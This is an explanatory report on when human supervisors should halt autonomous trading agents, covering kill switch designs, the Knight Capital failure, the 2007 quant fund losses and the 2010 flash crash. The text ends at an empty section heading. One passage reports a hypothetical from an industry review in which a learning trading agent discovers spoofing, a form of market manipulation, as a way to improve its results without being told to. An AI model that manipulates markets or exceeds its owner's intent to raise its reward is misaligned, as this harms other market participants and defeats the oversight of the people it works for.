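# When to stop an autonomous trading agent: human decisions about kill switches in finance

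## What a kill switch stops and what the supervisor must decide

In automated trading, a kill switch stops a trading agent from sending orders, cancels its open orders, or does both. A trading agent is software that chooses and carries out financial transactions without a person approving each one. Some agents follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, some follow a policy learned from data, and the newest run on a language model. Each has a supervisor, the person with the authority and means to limit or stop it.

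An agent can send hundreds of orders in the time a person takes to read one, so the supervisor cannot check each one. Instead, the supervisor chooses whether to keep watching, limit the agent (for example, by capping its holdings or slowing its orders), or halt it. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry's trade body, FIA, describes using the kill switch as a "qualitative decision" for when other measures have failed or are not feasible. A person must therefore judge when to halt the agent, which is hardest when the agent is making money in a way nobody expected.

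### From signal to position

This example follows an invented trade in a share priced at $50. The steps inside the firm are modelled on a currency dealer's system described in *AI in Trading* (2026). That review, by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, is based on discussions with practitioners. The system first turns market prices, the firm's own holdings and texts such as news reports into signals, which are numbers meant to predict something. Models then use the signals to forecast the price, measure risk and estimate trading costs. An execution algorithm decides how, where and when to trade, and in this case produces an order to buy 2,000 shares at no more than $50. Before the order leaves the firm, automatic checks compare it with limits on size, price and position. These checks are separate from the AI components, so a bad forecast cannot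 loosen them.

The order goes next to a broker, which applies its own limits, and then to the exchange, which applies a third set and tries to match the order with sellers. FIA wants this overlap. The trader's size limit reflects its appetite for risk, the broker's reflects its review of the customer, and the exchange's keeps out orders too large for the market to absorb.

Only 1,200 shares are on offer at $50. The agent buys them, and the other 800 remain at the exchange as an open order, one that has not yet traded. The firm now has a position of 1,200 shares, worth $60,000, and an open order that could add $40,000 with no further action by the agent. FIA advises firms to count both when they check a position limit. Under a cap of 2,500 shares, a further order for 600 should fail because it would bring the total to 2,600 (1,200 + 800 + 600), even though the firm owns less than half of what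 the cap allows.

### Four ways to intervene

"Stopping" this agent could mean any of four things, and they leave the firm in different places.

| Intervention | The open order for 800 | The 1,200 shares held | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | Stays live | Kept | The position grows to 2,000 |
| Cancel open orders | Gone | Kept | The agent sends fresh orders |
| Flatten (trade out of all positions) | Stays live unless someone cancels it too | Sold | The agent buys again |
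| Revoke the agent's credentials | Stays live unless the exchange cancels it on disconnection | Kept | The position grows to 2,000 |

A typical kill switch blocks new orders and cancels open ones. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012) already described this design. Flattening positions is a separate and awkward operation because it requires new orders at whatever price the market will give. If a supervisor has blocked all orders, the block also stops the ones needed to flatten. Some kill switches therefore keep accepting orders that reduce risk while rejecting those that add to it.

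Credentials are the keys or logins that identify an agent to a broker or exchange. The bank BNY gives its "digital employees" their own credentials, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. With a separate login for each agent, a supervisor can lock out one without stopping the rest of the desk. But if the supervisor locks an agent out before its orders are cancelled, the agent can no longer cancel them itself. Many exchanges offer a service called cancel-on-disconnect, which tries to withdraw a session's orders when its connection drops. FIA wants this service to be optional because cancelling orders can itself add risk in some situations. Customers who reach the exchange through a broker's systems usually cannot rely on the service when their own link to the broker fails, and must ask the broker to cancel their orders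 by hand. FIA therefore also asks exchanges for an independent channel through which firms can see and cancel orders when the trading connection is down.

### How cancelling orders can raise exposure

Suppose an agent owns $10 million of shares and has sold $10 million of matching futures. A future is a contract to trade something at a set price on a later date, and the seller gains when the price falls. If the market drops 2%, the firm loses $200,000 on the shares and makes $200,000 on the futures. If the shares are worth *S* and the futures sold are worth *F*, the firm loses *r* × (*S* − *F*) when the market falls by a fraction *r*. This loss is zero when *S* equals *F*.

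Now the agent decides to close the whole trade. It quickly buys back the futures, but its order to sell the shares is still waiting when the supervisor notices the burst of activity and presses the kill switch. The switch cancels the share sale, which would have brought the exposure back to zero. *F* is now zero and *S* is still $10 million, so the same 2% fall costs $200,000, with no offsetting gain.

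A switch that lets risk-reducing orders through would help, provided it uses accurate data on the firm's overall position. Selling futures again would restore the hedge, but a control that covers only the futures market will count that sale as a new $10 million bet and reject it. FIA concedes that firms trading through several channels find it difficult to assemble an accurate picture of their positions quickly. The supervisor therefore needs to know what the agent holds and which of its open orders protect those holdings before using the switch.

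### Two errors

A supervisor can err by stopping a sound agent or by leaving a harmful one running. Stopping a sound agent, a false alarm, loses the profit it would have made and adds any cost of closing its positions. It sometimes also breaks a hedge, as in the example above. If the agent quotes prices to clients, they lose those quotes as well.

The second error costs more the longer the detection delay, which is the time between the start of the harmful behaviour and the alarm or halt. An agent losing $20,000 a minute loses $100,000 if someone halts it after five minutes and $1.2 million if someone halts it after an hour. This is why the 2012 failure at the US firm Knight Capital, where staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading, became the standard warning.

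A more sensitive alarm tends to catch faults sooner but also to go off more often by mistake, and because serious faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Imagine a bank that runs 400 agents for 250 trading days a year, or 100,000 agent-days. Each agent misbehaves on one day in 1,000, and the alarm catches nine in ten of those bad days but also goes off on one good day in 100. That gives 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. A supervisor who has learned this from experience has a reasonable case for waiting for more evidence, but waiting is expensive when the alarm is real. It may still be better to act at once, since one missed fault may cost more than a great many needless halts.

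### Why losses set off alarms and gains seldom do

Most alarms are designed to catch losses and excessive risk, not unusual profits. An illustrative scheme for individual traders on the community site NexusFi issues a warning when the day's loss passes 40% of the permitted maximum, when the account uses more than 60% of its margin (the collateral behind its trades), or when the strategy does worse than its past record. An agent that suddenly earns three times its usual profit may not trigger any of these warnings. The professional controls that FMSB lists also focus on limiting losses and risk: bands on price, maximum order sizes, and limits on position or risk tied to profit and loss.

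Alarms favor losses over profits for a practical reason. A loss reduces capital, and the firm knows roughly how much it can afford to lose. To set an alarm for too much profit, the firm would need to estimate how much the agent should be earning, which it can do from the agent's positions and the market's moves. If an agent held $10 million of shares while they rose 1%, the rise accounts for $100,000 of profit. If the agent booked $400,000, the other $300,000 is unexplained. It may come from skill, a pricing mistake, a position larger than the records show, or a forbidden tactic, and the supervisor cannot tell which from the amount alone.

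An agent can therefore be profitable without doing what its owner intended. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two dealers quote prices for the bonds of medium-sized companies using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards its actions bring. An agent trained to get the best execution might learn that placing large orders on the opposite side of the market and quickly cancelling them changes its chances of trading. Regulators call this spoofing and treat it as market manipulation. The agent's results improve, though nobody told it to do this. Another agent in the same case wrongly treats price moves caused by its own trading as a signal and trades faster. If it is buying, its earlier purchases show a gain while the price climbs, but it runs into trouble when it tries to sell.

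A simple loss limit could fail to stop the spoofing agent but halt one that is doing what its owner asked. For example, an agent that hedges a share portfolio loses money on the hedge whenever shares rise.

FMSB recommends independent controls that search the orders themselves for prohibited patterns, with one named person responsible for the code and another for its use in the business. It also advises firms to put less effort into explaining a complex model's inner workings and more into monitoring its outputs. This is sound advice for catching tactics someone has already described, but it helps less with a new, profitable tactic. FMSB accepts that agents this independent would raise hard questions about how to test them and whether the controls around them were reasonably designed.

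### How far firms had let AI agents trade by late 2026

By then, rule-following agents had traded at scale for many years, but agents built on recent AI mostly had not. In February 2026 FMSB reported that no market-facing AI in wholesale markets ran with full autonomy, and that AI was most commonly used in small modules of larger systems, such as price forecasts or measures of how easily a security trades. Language models are slow by market standards, so in FMSB's currency-dealing example they turn news into signals several steps away from any order. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, though she added that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, so both accounts rest on the same evidence, drawn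 from discussions among FMSB's own members. One example of the research use is AlphaGPT, a system at the hedge fund manager Man Group that, according to the CFA Institute, comes up with trading ideas, codes them and tests them on past data.

The Bank of England published broader figures in October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), based on a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator. The breakdown below is from Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

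| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

These percentages cover all of a firm's business, and the 80% refers to software that helps people decide rather than software that trades. Fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The same article names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and their answers were self-reported. Just 24% said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from outside suppliers, which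 bears directly on supervision.

Traders were sceptical as well. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the traders interviewed expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Before a bond-trading conference in Boston, one participant told Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, "The honest answer is not yet." Traders have jobs to protect, and Barnes suspected that the panel discussions reflected the more conservative end of what firms were building. Some managers were already considering smaller teams. One, in *AI could shrink trader roles* (Risk.net), wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a supervising risk manager, which would leave one person to decide when to stop all eight agents.

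Retail brokers moved faster and began connecting customers' AI agents to trading accounts in early 2026, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). At ThinkMarkets, one of the first to do so, most people still used the connection for analysis and research in August, though the trading volume it generated was growing. There was reason for caution, because in public contests with real money, most of the AI models lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions from identical instructions.

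At the end of September the US broker Robinhood opened ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day for each of those accounts. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, lets the customer cap the size of trades, and offers an optional approval step. A customer can also disconnect the agent quickly, but this does not sell the shares it has already bought. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for what their agents do. The supervisor is a private individual, and one advertised use is a strategy that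 runs overnight while the customer sleeps.

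## Knight Capital, 2012: searching for the fault while the system kept trading

On 1 August 2012, an order-routing program at Knight Capital spent about 45 minutes making trades that nobody had asked for. Knight, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on them. Its staff noticed within minutes that something was wrong, but they spent most of the time before the program was stopped looking for the cause.

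The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How 212 orders became four million trades

The program, called SMARS, was a rule-following agent. It took customers' orders from other parts of Knight's systems, split each one into smaller orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wants to buy 500 shares and SMARS sends orders for 100 at a time, it has to stop after five have traded, so it needs a running count of the shares already bought.

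An old SMARS function named Power Peg used such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's sequence so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. The move had broken the old function, which would now keep sending orders with nothing to stop it if anyone switched it on.

Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to launch a program to attract small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code, so that "yes" would run the new code instead. Starting on 27 July, its technicians installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but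 a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order, and nearly 1,500 a second.

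Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. These positions nearly offset each other, so a 2% fall in the whole market would have cost Knight only about $7 million (2% of the $350 million difference). Knight lost money because its own trades moved prices. In 75 of the stocks, it accounted for more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, it made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Its orders pushed prices up where it was buying and down where it was selling, and it then had to reverse those trades. The loss was about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion, roughly what price moves of that size would produce.

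### What the staff could see

The first sign of the fault came before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS, with the error description "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC regards them as a missed chance to fix the fault before 9:30. To use that chance, a recipient would have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it, and not assume that "disabled" meant it was safely off. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a 2013 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, web-operations engineer John Allspaw asked whether the recipients had seen such emails before and whether they trusted them. The SEC's order does not answer either question.

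At the open, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit but was not connected to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. SMARS added an average of about $2.5 million of positions a second over the 45 minutes. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit within the first second, and even at a hundredth of that pace, in under a minute and a half. An automatic block at the limit would have caught the fault almost at once, but staff could not quickly work out where the new positions were coming from because the account held positions from several sources.

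Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, did not help much. It showed positions only after trades had happened and could not stop an order. It raised no alerts, and it did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. It also fell behind under heavy volume, and its reports on 1 August were inaccurate.

*Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reported days later that exchange officials and some Knight employees had sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers in the first minutes of trading. A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts the exchange's first call at about 9:35. Knight's traders and their supervisors then struggled to find which system was at fault, and the exchange called several more times before deciding to shut the firm off. That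 account relies on unnamed sources, and according to the SEC's order, Knight itself stopped the orders, so it is unclear who ended the trading.

### Why they diagnosed instead of disconnecting

Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find and fix the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market.

Why they chose this is harder to establish. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that Knight had not explained the delay even to its own employees. The SEC was checking whether the firm had complied with a rule, and Allspaw's main complaint in Kitchen Soap is that readers mistake its findings for an explanation. He argues that a list of what people failed to do leaves out why their actions made sense to them at the time. He would want to know what the team had on their screens, whether the symptoms looked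 familiar, and whether they discussed what to do or acted individually.

The circumstances suggest some of the reasons Knight left SMARS connected. The 33 Account did not show a source and the monitor was running late, so the staff had poor evidence that SMARS was at fault. SMARS also carried customers' orders, at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, and disconnecting it would have interrupted them on the day of a product launch. Knight had also handed the problem to technicians, whose normal job is to find a fault and repair it.

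In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse. Rolling back was an obvious thing to try because the trouble had started the same morning the new software went live, and Allspaw thinks the decision should surprise no engineer. But the fault was in the old code, which was still running on the eighth server because that server had never received the update. The rollback put the old code on all eight. The previous week's orders had not carried the flag that set off Power Peg in the old code, but flagged orders were still arriving that morning, and they now set it off on the other seven servers as well.

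Any repair to a system that nobody yet understands is partly an experiment. If the technicians had disconnected SMARS first, it would have sent no more orders to the market, even if they had then made the same wrong guess.

### The case for disconnecting first

A supervisor who sees that a router's output cannot be right given its input has enough information to disconnect it, even without knowing what is wrong. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison would have shown that a few hundred customer orders were generating vastly more outgoing orders, and staff could have recognized the problem without knowing about Power Peg.

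Stopping would probably also have cost Knight little. TD Ameritrade, a large broker that sent customers' orders to Knight, described it to the press that week as "one of many order routing destinations". Brokers like that could have sent their orders elsewhere for an hour. Knight would have lost some business and suffered some embarrassment. Cancelling the open orders would not have broken a hedge, because the unwanted positions were not protecting anything.

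Other traders were baffled at the time. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if the faulty trading had lasted even a minute or two. But Lauer already knew the outcome, and Allspaw's second objection is that people tend to judge a decision by its result. In Kitchen Soap, he asks whether anyone would think Knight just as careless if the same mistakes had cost it $1,000.

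Unlike Knight, the NYSE deliberately stopped trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a problem in its own systems. Allspaw (2019) calls this a sacrifice decision because the exchange accepted a sure loss of profit and reputation to avoid risking something worse. He and three colleagues sent the New York Times a piece praising the halt, but the newspaper instead ran an article that treated it as an overreaction to an ordinary glitch. Critics attacked the exchange for stopping even though they had attacked Knight for failing to stop, so a supervisor has little reason to expect thanks for acting early.

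Allspaw is right that the SEC's order does not explain what the staff did. But the case for disconnecting first concerns what a firm should decide before the next incident, when nobody is under pressure, and it doesn't depend on the staff having been foolish. Allspaw's own praise for the exchange supports it. A reader who commented on his 2013 post as "JC" went further, arguing that talk of hindsight was irrelevant because the SEC had told brokers, years before the accident, to put risk controls at the gateway to the market. Allspaw replied that the SEC's rule asks only for "appropriate" limits and leaves each firm to interpret the word. That is true, but no reasonable interpretation covers an account that could exceed its limit more than three thousand times over without any order being blocked. An automatic limit also works without requiring the staff to make a good decision under extreme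 pressure.

The argument is strongest for a system like SMARS, whose unwanted orders served no purpose, and weaker for an agent halfway through closing a hedged trade.

### What a minute of delay cost

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. *Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, gives much the same figure. At that rate, stopping at 9:35, when the exchange reportedly first called, would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

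The true figure was probably lower, because the trading built up over time. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared the volume in all NYSE stocks that morning with the average for the previous seven days.

| Time on 1 August | NYSE volume compared with the recent average |
|---|---|
| First minute of trading | 12% higher |
| Third minute | 116% higher |
| 9:58 a.m. (the peak) | Six times greater |
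| 10:15 a.m. | Close to the average |

These figures include everyone's trades, not just Knight's, but they suggest that the early minutes cost Knight much less than the later ones. If the rate of loss had risen steadily from zero, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to under $6 million. The actual rise was less regular, since volume fell sharply after 9:58. Even so, acting early was worth more than the average loss per minute implies. A supervisor who spent the first five minutes waiting for better information would have lost relatively little in that time, but the minutes that followed would have been much more expensive.

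The average also spreads the whole loss over the time SMARS was trading, but part of the $460 million came from closing out the positions afterward. Knight still held them when the orders stopped, and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount. That part of the loss depended on how large the positions had grown and how badly Knight needed to get rid of them. A day after the event, Knight publicly estimated the loss at $440 million. The firm survived on emergency financing, and in July 2013 its parent company combined with a competitor, GETCO.

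### The rule Knight broke

The SEC had adopted a rule for this kind of failure less than two years earlier. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or that let customers do so through them. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that introduced the rule, required these brokers to set up, document and maintain controls on the risks of market access. Most of the rule was in force from July 2011 and the rest from that November, so all of it applied to Knight when the failure occurred.

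| What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Controls that block orders exceeding a preset credit or capital limit, for each customer and for the firm | A monitor that could not block orders, and no automatic firm-wide limit |
| Controls that block erroneous orders, whether wrong in price or size or duplicated | Checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but inadequate ones on what left it |
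| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| A review at least once a year, and a chief executive's certificate that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" in place |

Knight capped the prices SMARS could pay or accept to within 9.5% of the best quote in the market. The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

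Besides these specific duties, brokers have a general duty to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading directly on the market. The SEC relied on this duty for the finding that matters most to a supervisor, that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had published no formal guidance on the rule, which made the order the best evidence of how the SEC interpreted it. Under that interpretation, a broker also needs controls that halt a system when it malfunctions. The rule does not mention a kill switch by name, whereas the European rule explicitly requires one. Because Knight settled, no court tested the SEC's interpretation in this case.

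The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, according to a footnote in the order. SMARS had nothing comparable, perhaps because the firm saw a router as a way to carry out other people's decisions rather than as something that could build up a position of its own. When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, it mostly listed existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

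A limit on the size of SMARS's position would have triggered sooner than a profit-and-loss limit. A profit-and-loss limit might have been the wrong tool, because a program whose own trading moves prices can look profitable until it tries to close its positions.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate price quotes on a Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, set it to stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

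### How the US rules stand in 2026

Rule 15c3-5 is still in force, and firms still break it in familiar ways. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that some firms set limits at levels that make no sense for their business, or leave certain types of order out of their price checks. Others run several separate risk systems and never look at the total, or depend on an outside supplier's controls without understanding how they work. FINRA gives no figures for how common these failures are.

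FINRA also recommends hard blocks for bond orders that would breach a limit. A hard block rejects the order, and the person entering it cannot override the block. FINRA says firms should test that these blocks trigger when they should. A soft block is a warning that the person can dismiss. FINRA wants staff who dismiss one to write down why they released the order, and a supervisor to review the reasons. It also wants firms to make sure that a limit raised for the day returns to its old level afterwards.

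In June 2026 the SEC proposed scrapping Rule 611, which is meant to stop US share trading venues from executing orders at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists the market access rule among those the proposal would amend. That amendment is minor and would remove a single exception, for brokers that route share orders on behalf of an exchange to comply with Rule 611. Those brokers would then have to meet the full requirements, and the main duties would stay the same for everyone else. The deadline for comments was 17 August, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026).

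The broker has these duties whether an order comes from a person or from a customer's software, so they also cover the retail agents that Robinhood and others now connect to their systems. A broker's controls should stop such an agent from sending an enormous order or the same order a thousand times, but they are not designed to catch a series of normal-sized orders that the customer would not have wanted.

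The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures separately, may go further. *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the commission's chairman, Michael Selig, has indicated that it may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice. He said the agency was already meeting firms that want to build AI models into trading-advice software and exchanges.

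## August 2007 and May 2010: when stopping does harm

Disconnecting SMARS would probably have cost Knight little, but in two earlier episodes stopping did harm. In August 2007, hedge funds that cut their positions to contain losses pushed prices further against one another, and many then missed much of the recovery. In May 2010, trading firms' systems paused as a precaution while prices were falling, which removed buyers from the market.

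### The quant funds' bad week

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with mathematical models had the worst losses in their history. Most were market-neutral, meaning they owned some shares and had sold an equal value of others short (borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less). Gains and losses from a rise or fall in the whole market should then cancel out. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the heavy losses began. By that Wednesday one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month, and a Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% in the week.

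Hedge funds rarely disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, built a simple substitute and ran it on the prices of about 3,700 US shares. Each day their strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With *N* shares, the weight of share *i* in the portfolio is

*w*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) × (*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ)

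where *R*ᵢ is the share's return yesterday and *R*ₘ is the average return of all the shares. If a share lagged the average by two percentage points, the strategy buys twice as much of it as of a share that lagged by one. The weights add up to zero, so purchases equal short sales. The strategy makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse and loses money when they continue.

By 2007 this strategy was no longer very profitable. The average return, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006 as investors put more money into the same opportunities. Funds made up the difference by borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund needed leverage of about 8 to 1 in 2006 to earn what the strategy had earned in 1998 at 2 to 1. At 8 to 1, $25 million of the fund's own capital supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales. A gain or loss of $1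 million on that portfolio is 4% of the fund's capital.

The table shows the simulated daily returns at 8 to 1. The last column adds them up, assuming the fund keeps its positions the same size whatever it has lost and can close them at each day's final prices without extra cost.

| Day in August 2007 | Return that day | Result for the week if the manager closed everything that evening |
|---|---|---|
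| Monday 6 | +2.01% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −4.64% | −2.63% |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.33% | −13.96% |
| Thursday 9 | −11.43% | −25.39% |
| Friday 10 | +23.67% | −1.72% |

A manager who closed every position on Thursday evening lost 25.39% for the week, while one who did nothing lost 1.72%, an ordinary bad week. On $25 million of capital, those losses are about $6.3 million and $430,000. A manager who halved the portfolio before trading opened on Thursday lost 7.8% for the week. The cut avoided 5.7 points of loss that day but missed 11.8 points of gain on Friday.

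How much stopping cost depended mostly on timing. Closing everything on Tuesday evening would have left the fund less than one point worse off than holding on, and it would have avoided the two worst days. The longer a manager waited for proof that something was wrong, the more it cost to stop. This is a particular danger for a strategy that bets on reversals, because the further prices overshoot, the more it can earn when they come back.

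### How one fund's caution became the next fund's loss

Khandani and Lo argue that one or more large market-neutral portfolios had to be closed quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back the shares it has sold short. The sales lower the prices of the shares it owned and the purchases raise the prices of the shares it had shorted, so any fund with similar positions loses on both.

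Many funds held similar positions because they used similar methods on the same historical data and so found the same opportunities. Many also relied on the same few commercial risk models. When losses came, funds cut their positions, some by choice and others because they had reached limits set by their lenders. Khandani and Lo call this "prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". The cuts caused more losses on Thursday, including at funds that had not yet sold anything.

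Drawdown limits, a common safeguard, make this worse. A drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its previous peak, and many firms reduce or stop trading when it reaches a set size. If ten funds hold the same shares and have similar limits, the first fund to reach its limit will push the next one toward its own.

Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account, because prices would have had no reason to jump back in a single day if the models had stopped working. Khandani and Lo describe their conclusions as tentative, since they had no access to the funds' records and used a simulated strategy as a stand-in for what the funds did. In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they used transactions data to place the main wave of selling on Monday 6 August, between the opening and 1 p.m., a day before the simulated losses began. They also found that firms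 that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August. The funds were therefore selling into a market where other participants had also pulled back.

### A fund may not survive long enough to wait

One objection is that holding on looks wise only because the rebound came on Friday. By Thursday evening, a manager had seen three days of losses far larger than any in the strategy's record, and nobody could know that Friday would be different.

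Suppose the manager thinks Friday will bring either a rebound of 23.67% or another loss of 11.43%. Holding on has a positive expected return if the chance of a rebound is above about one in three (11.43 ÷ 35.10). There were reasons to think it was at least that high. Little had happened in other markets on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the damage was concentrated in funds of one type, which suggested forced selling more than a broken model. But the S&P 500 fell 2.95% on Thursday, which made the cause harder to judge just as the manager had to decide whether to hold on.

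Averages are also a poor guide for a fund that borrows. At 8 to 1, a fund that started the week with $25 million had about $18.7 million left by Thursday evening and still held $200 million of positions. Its leverage had risen to almost 11 to 1 without any new trades. A lender who insisted on 8 to 1 would have made it close about $51 million of positions, roughly a quarter of the total, at the worst prices of the week. The fund would have lost half its capital with twice the leverage, and all of it before the rebound began with four times as much.

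The advice to wait is only useful to a fund with enough money or credit to cover its losses in the meantime. Khandani and Lo write that holding on took "fortitude (and the credit lines)". A supervisor can do more about this before a crisis than during one, by borrowing less or by arranging credit that a lender cannot withdraw overnight. Cutting positions early, while the cost is small, also helps. A fund that has done none of these things may have to halt on Thursday even if its manager correctly believes that prices will recover.

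### 6 May 2010: the buyers who paused

Three years later, a similar withdrawal took minutes instead of days. The fullest official account is the joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC.

US shares had been falling for most of the day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company used an algorithm set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

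That setting used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, and volume was misleading that afternoon. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, but such firms seldom hold anything for long, and they soon began reselling them, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, and ended up owning only about 200 more. Under the 9% rule, that much volume meant selling roughly 2,400 more contracts. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes.

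Shares fell with the futures, and automated systems at many trading firms paused in response. This was sensible for each firm, because a price move that large and fast could mean that the data feed was faulty or that the firm's own software had gone wrong, and a firm that keeps trading on bad prices can lose a lot of money in a minute. After the pause, some firms traded less and others left the market.

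With so many buyers gone, some sell orders met only stub quotes. Firms post these quotes at absurd prices, such as one cent, to satisfy a duty to quote, and never expect to trade on them. Shares in some well-known companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell about 600 points in five minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. By 3:07 p.m. the share market had regained most of the 600 points.

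The staff report credits the pause with giving people time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset, in a passage reposted by Misunderstood Finance (2010). The timing supports this, and so does the behaviour of the large seller, whose program ran for about 20 minutes and so was still selling while prices recovered. A shortage of buyers therefore explains the worst of the fall better than the sale alone.

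This is still only one event, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned anyway. The Dow reached its low at about 2:47, more than a minute after the futures reopened, so the pause did not immediately stop shares from falling. Investigators later disagreed about the source of the selling pressure. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with spoofing the same futures, and the CFTC said he was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance. That adds a cause for the initial pressure but does not change what happened when the buyers paused.

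### Why ten careful halts can do what one cannot

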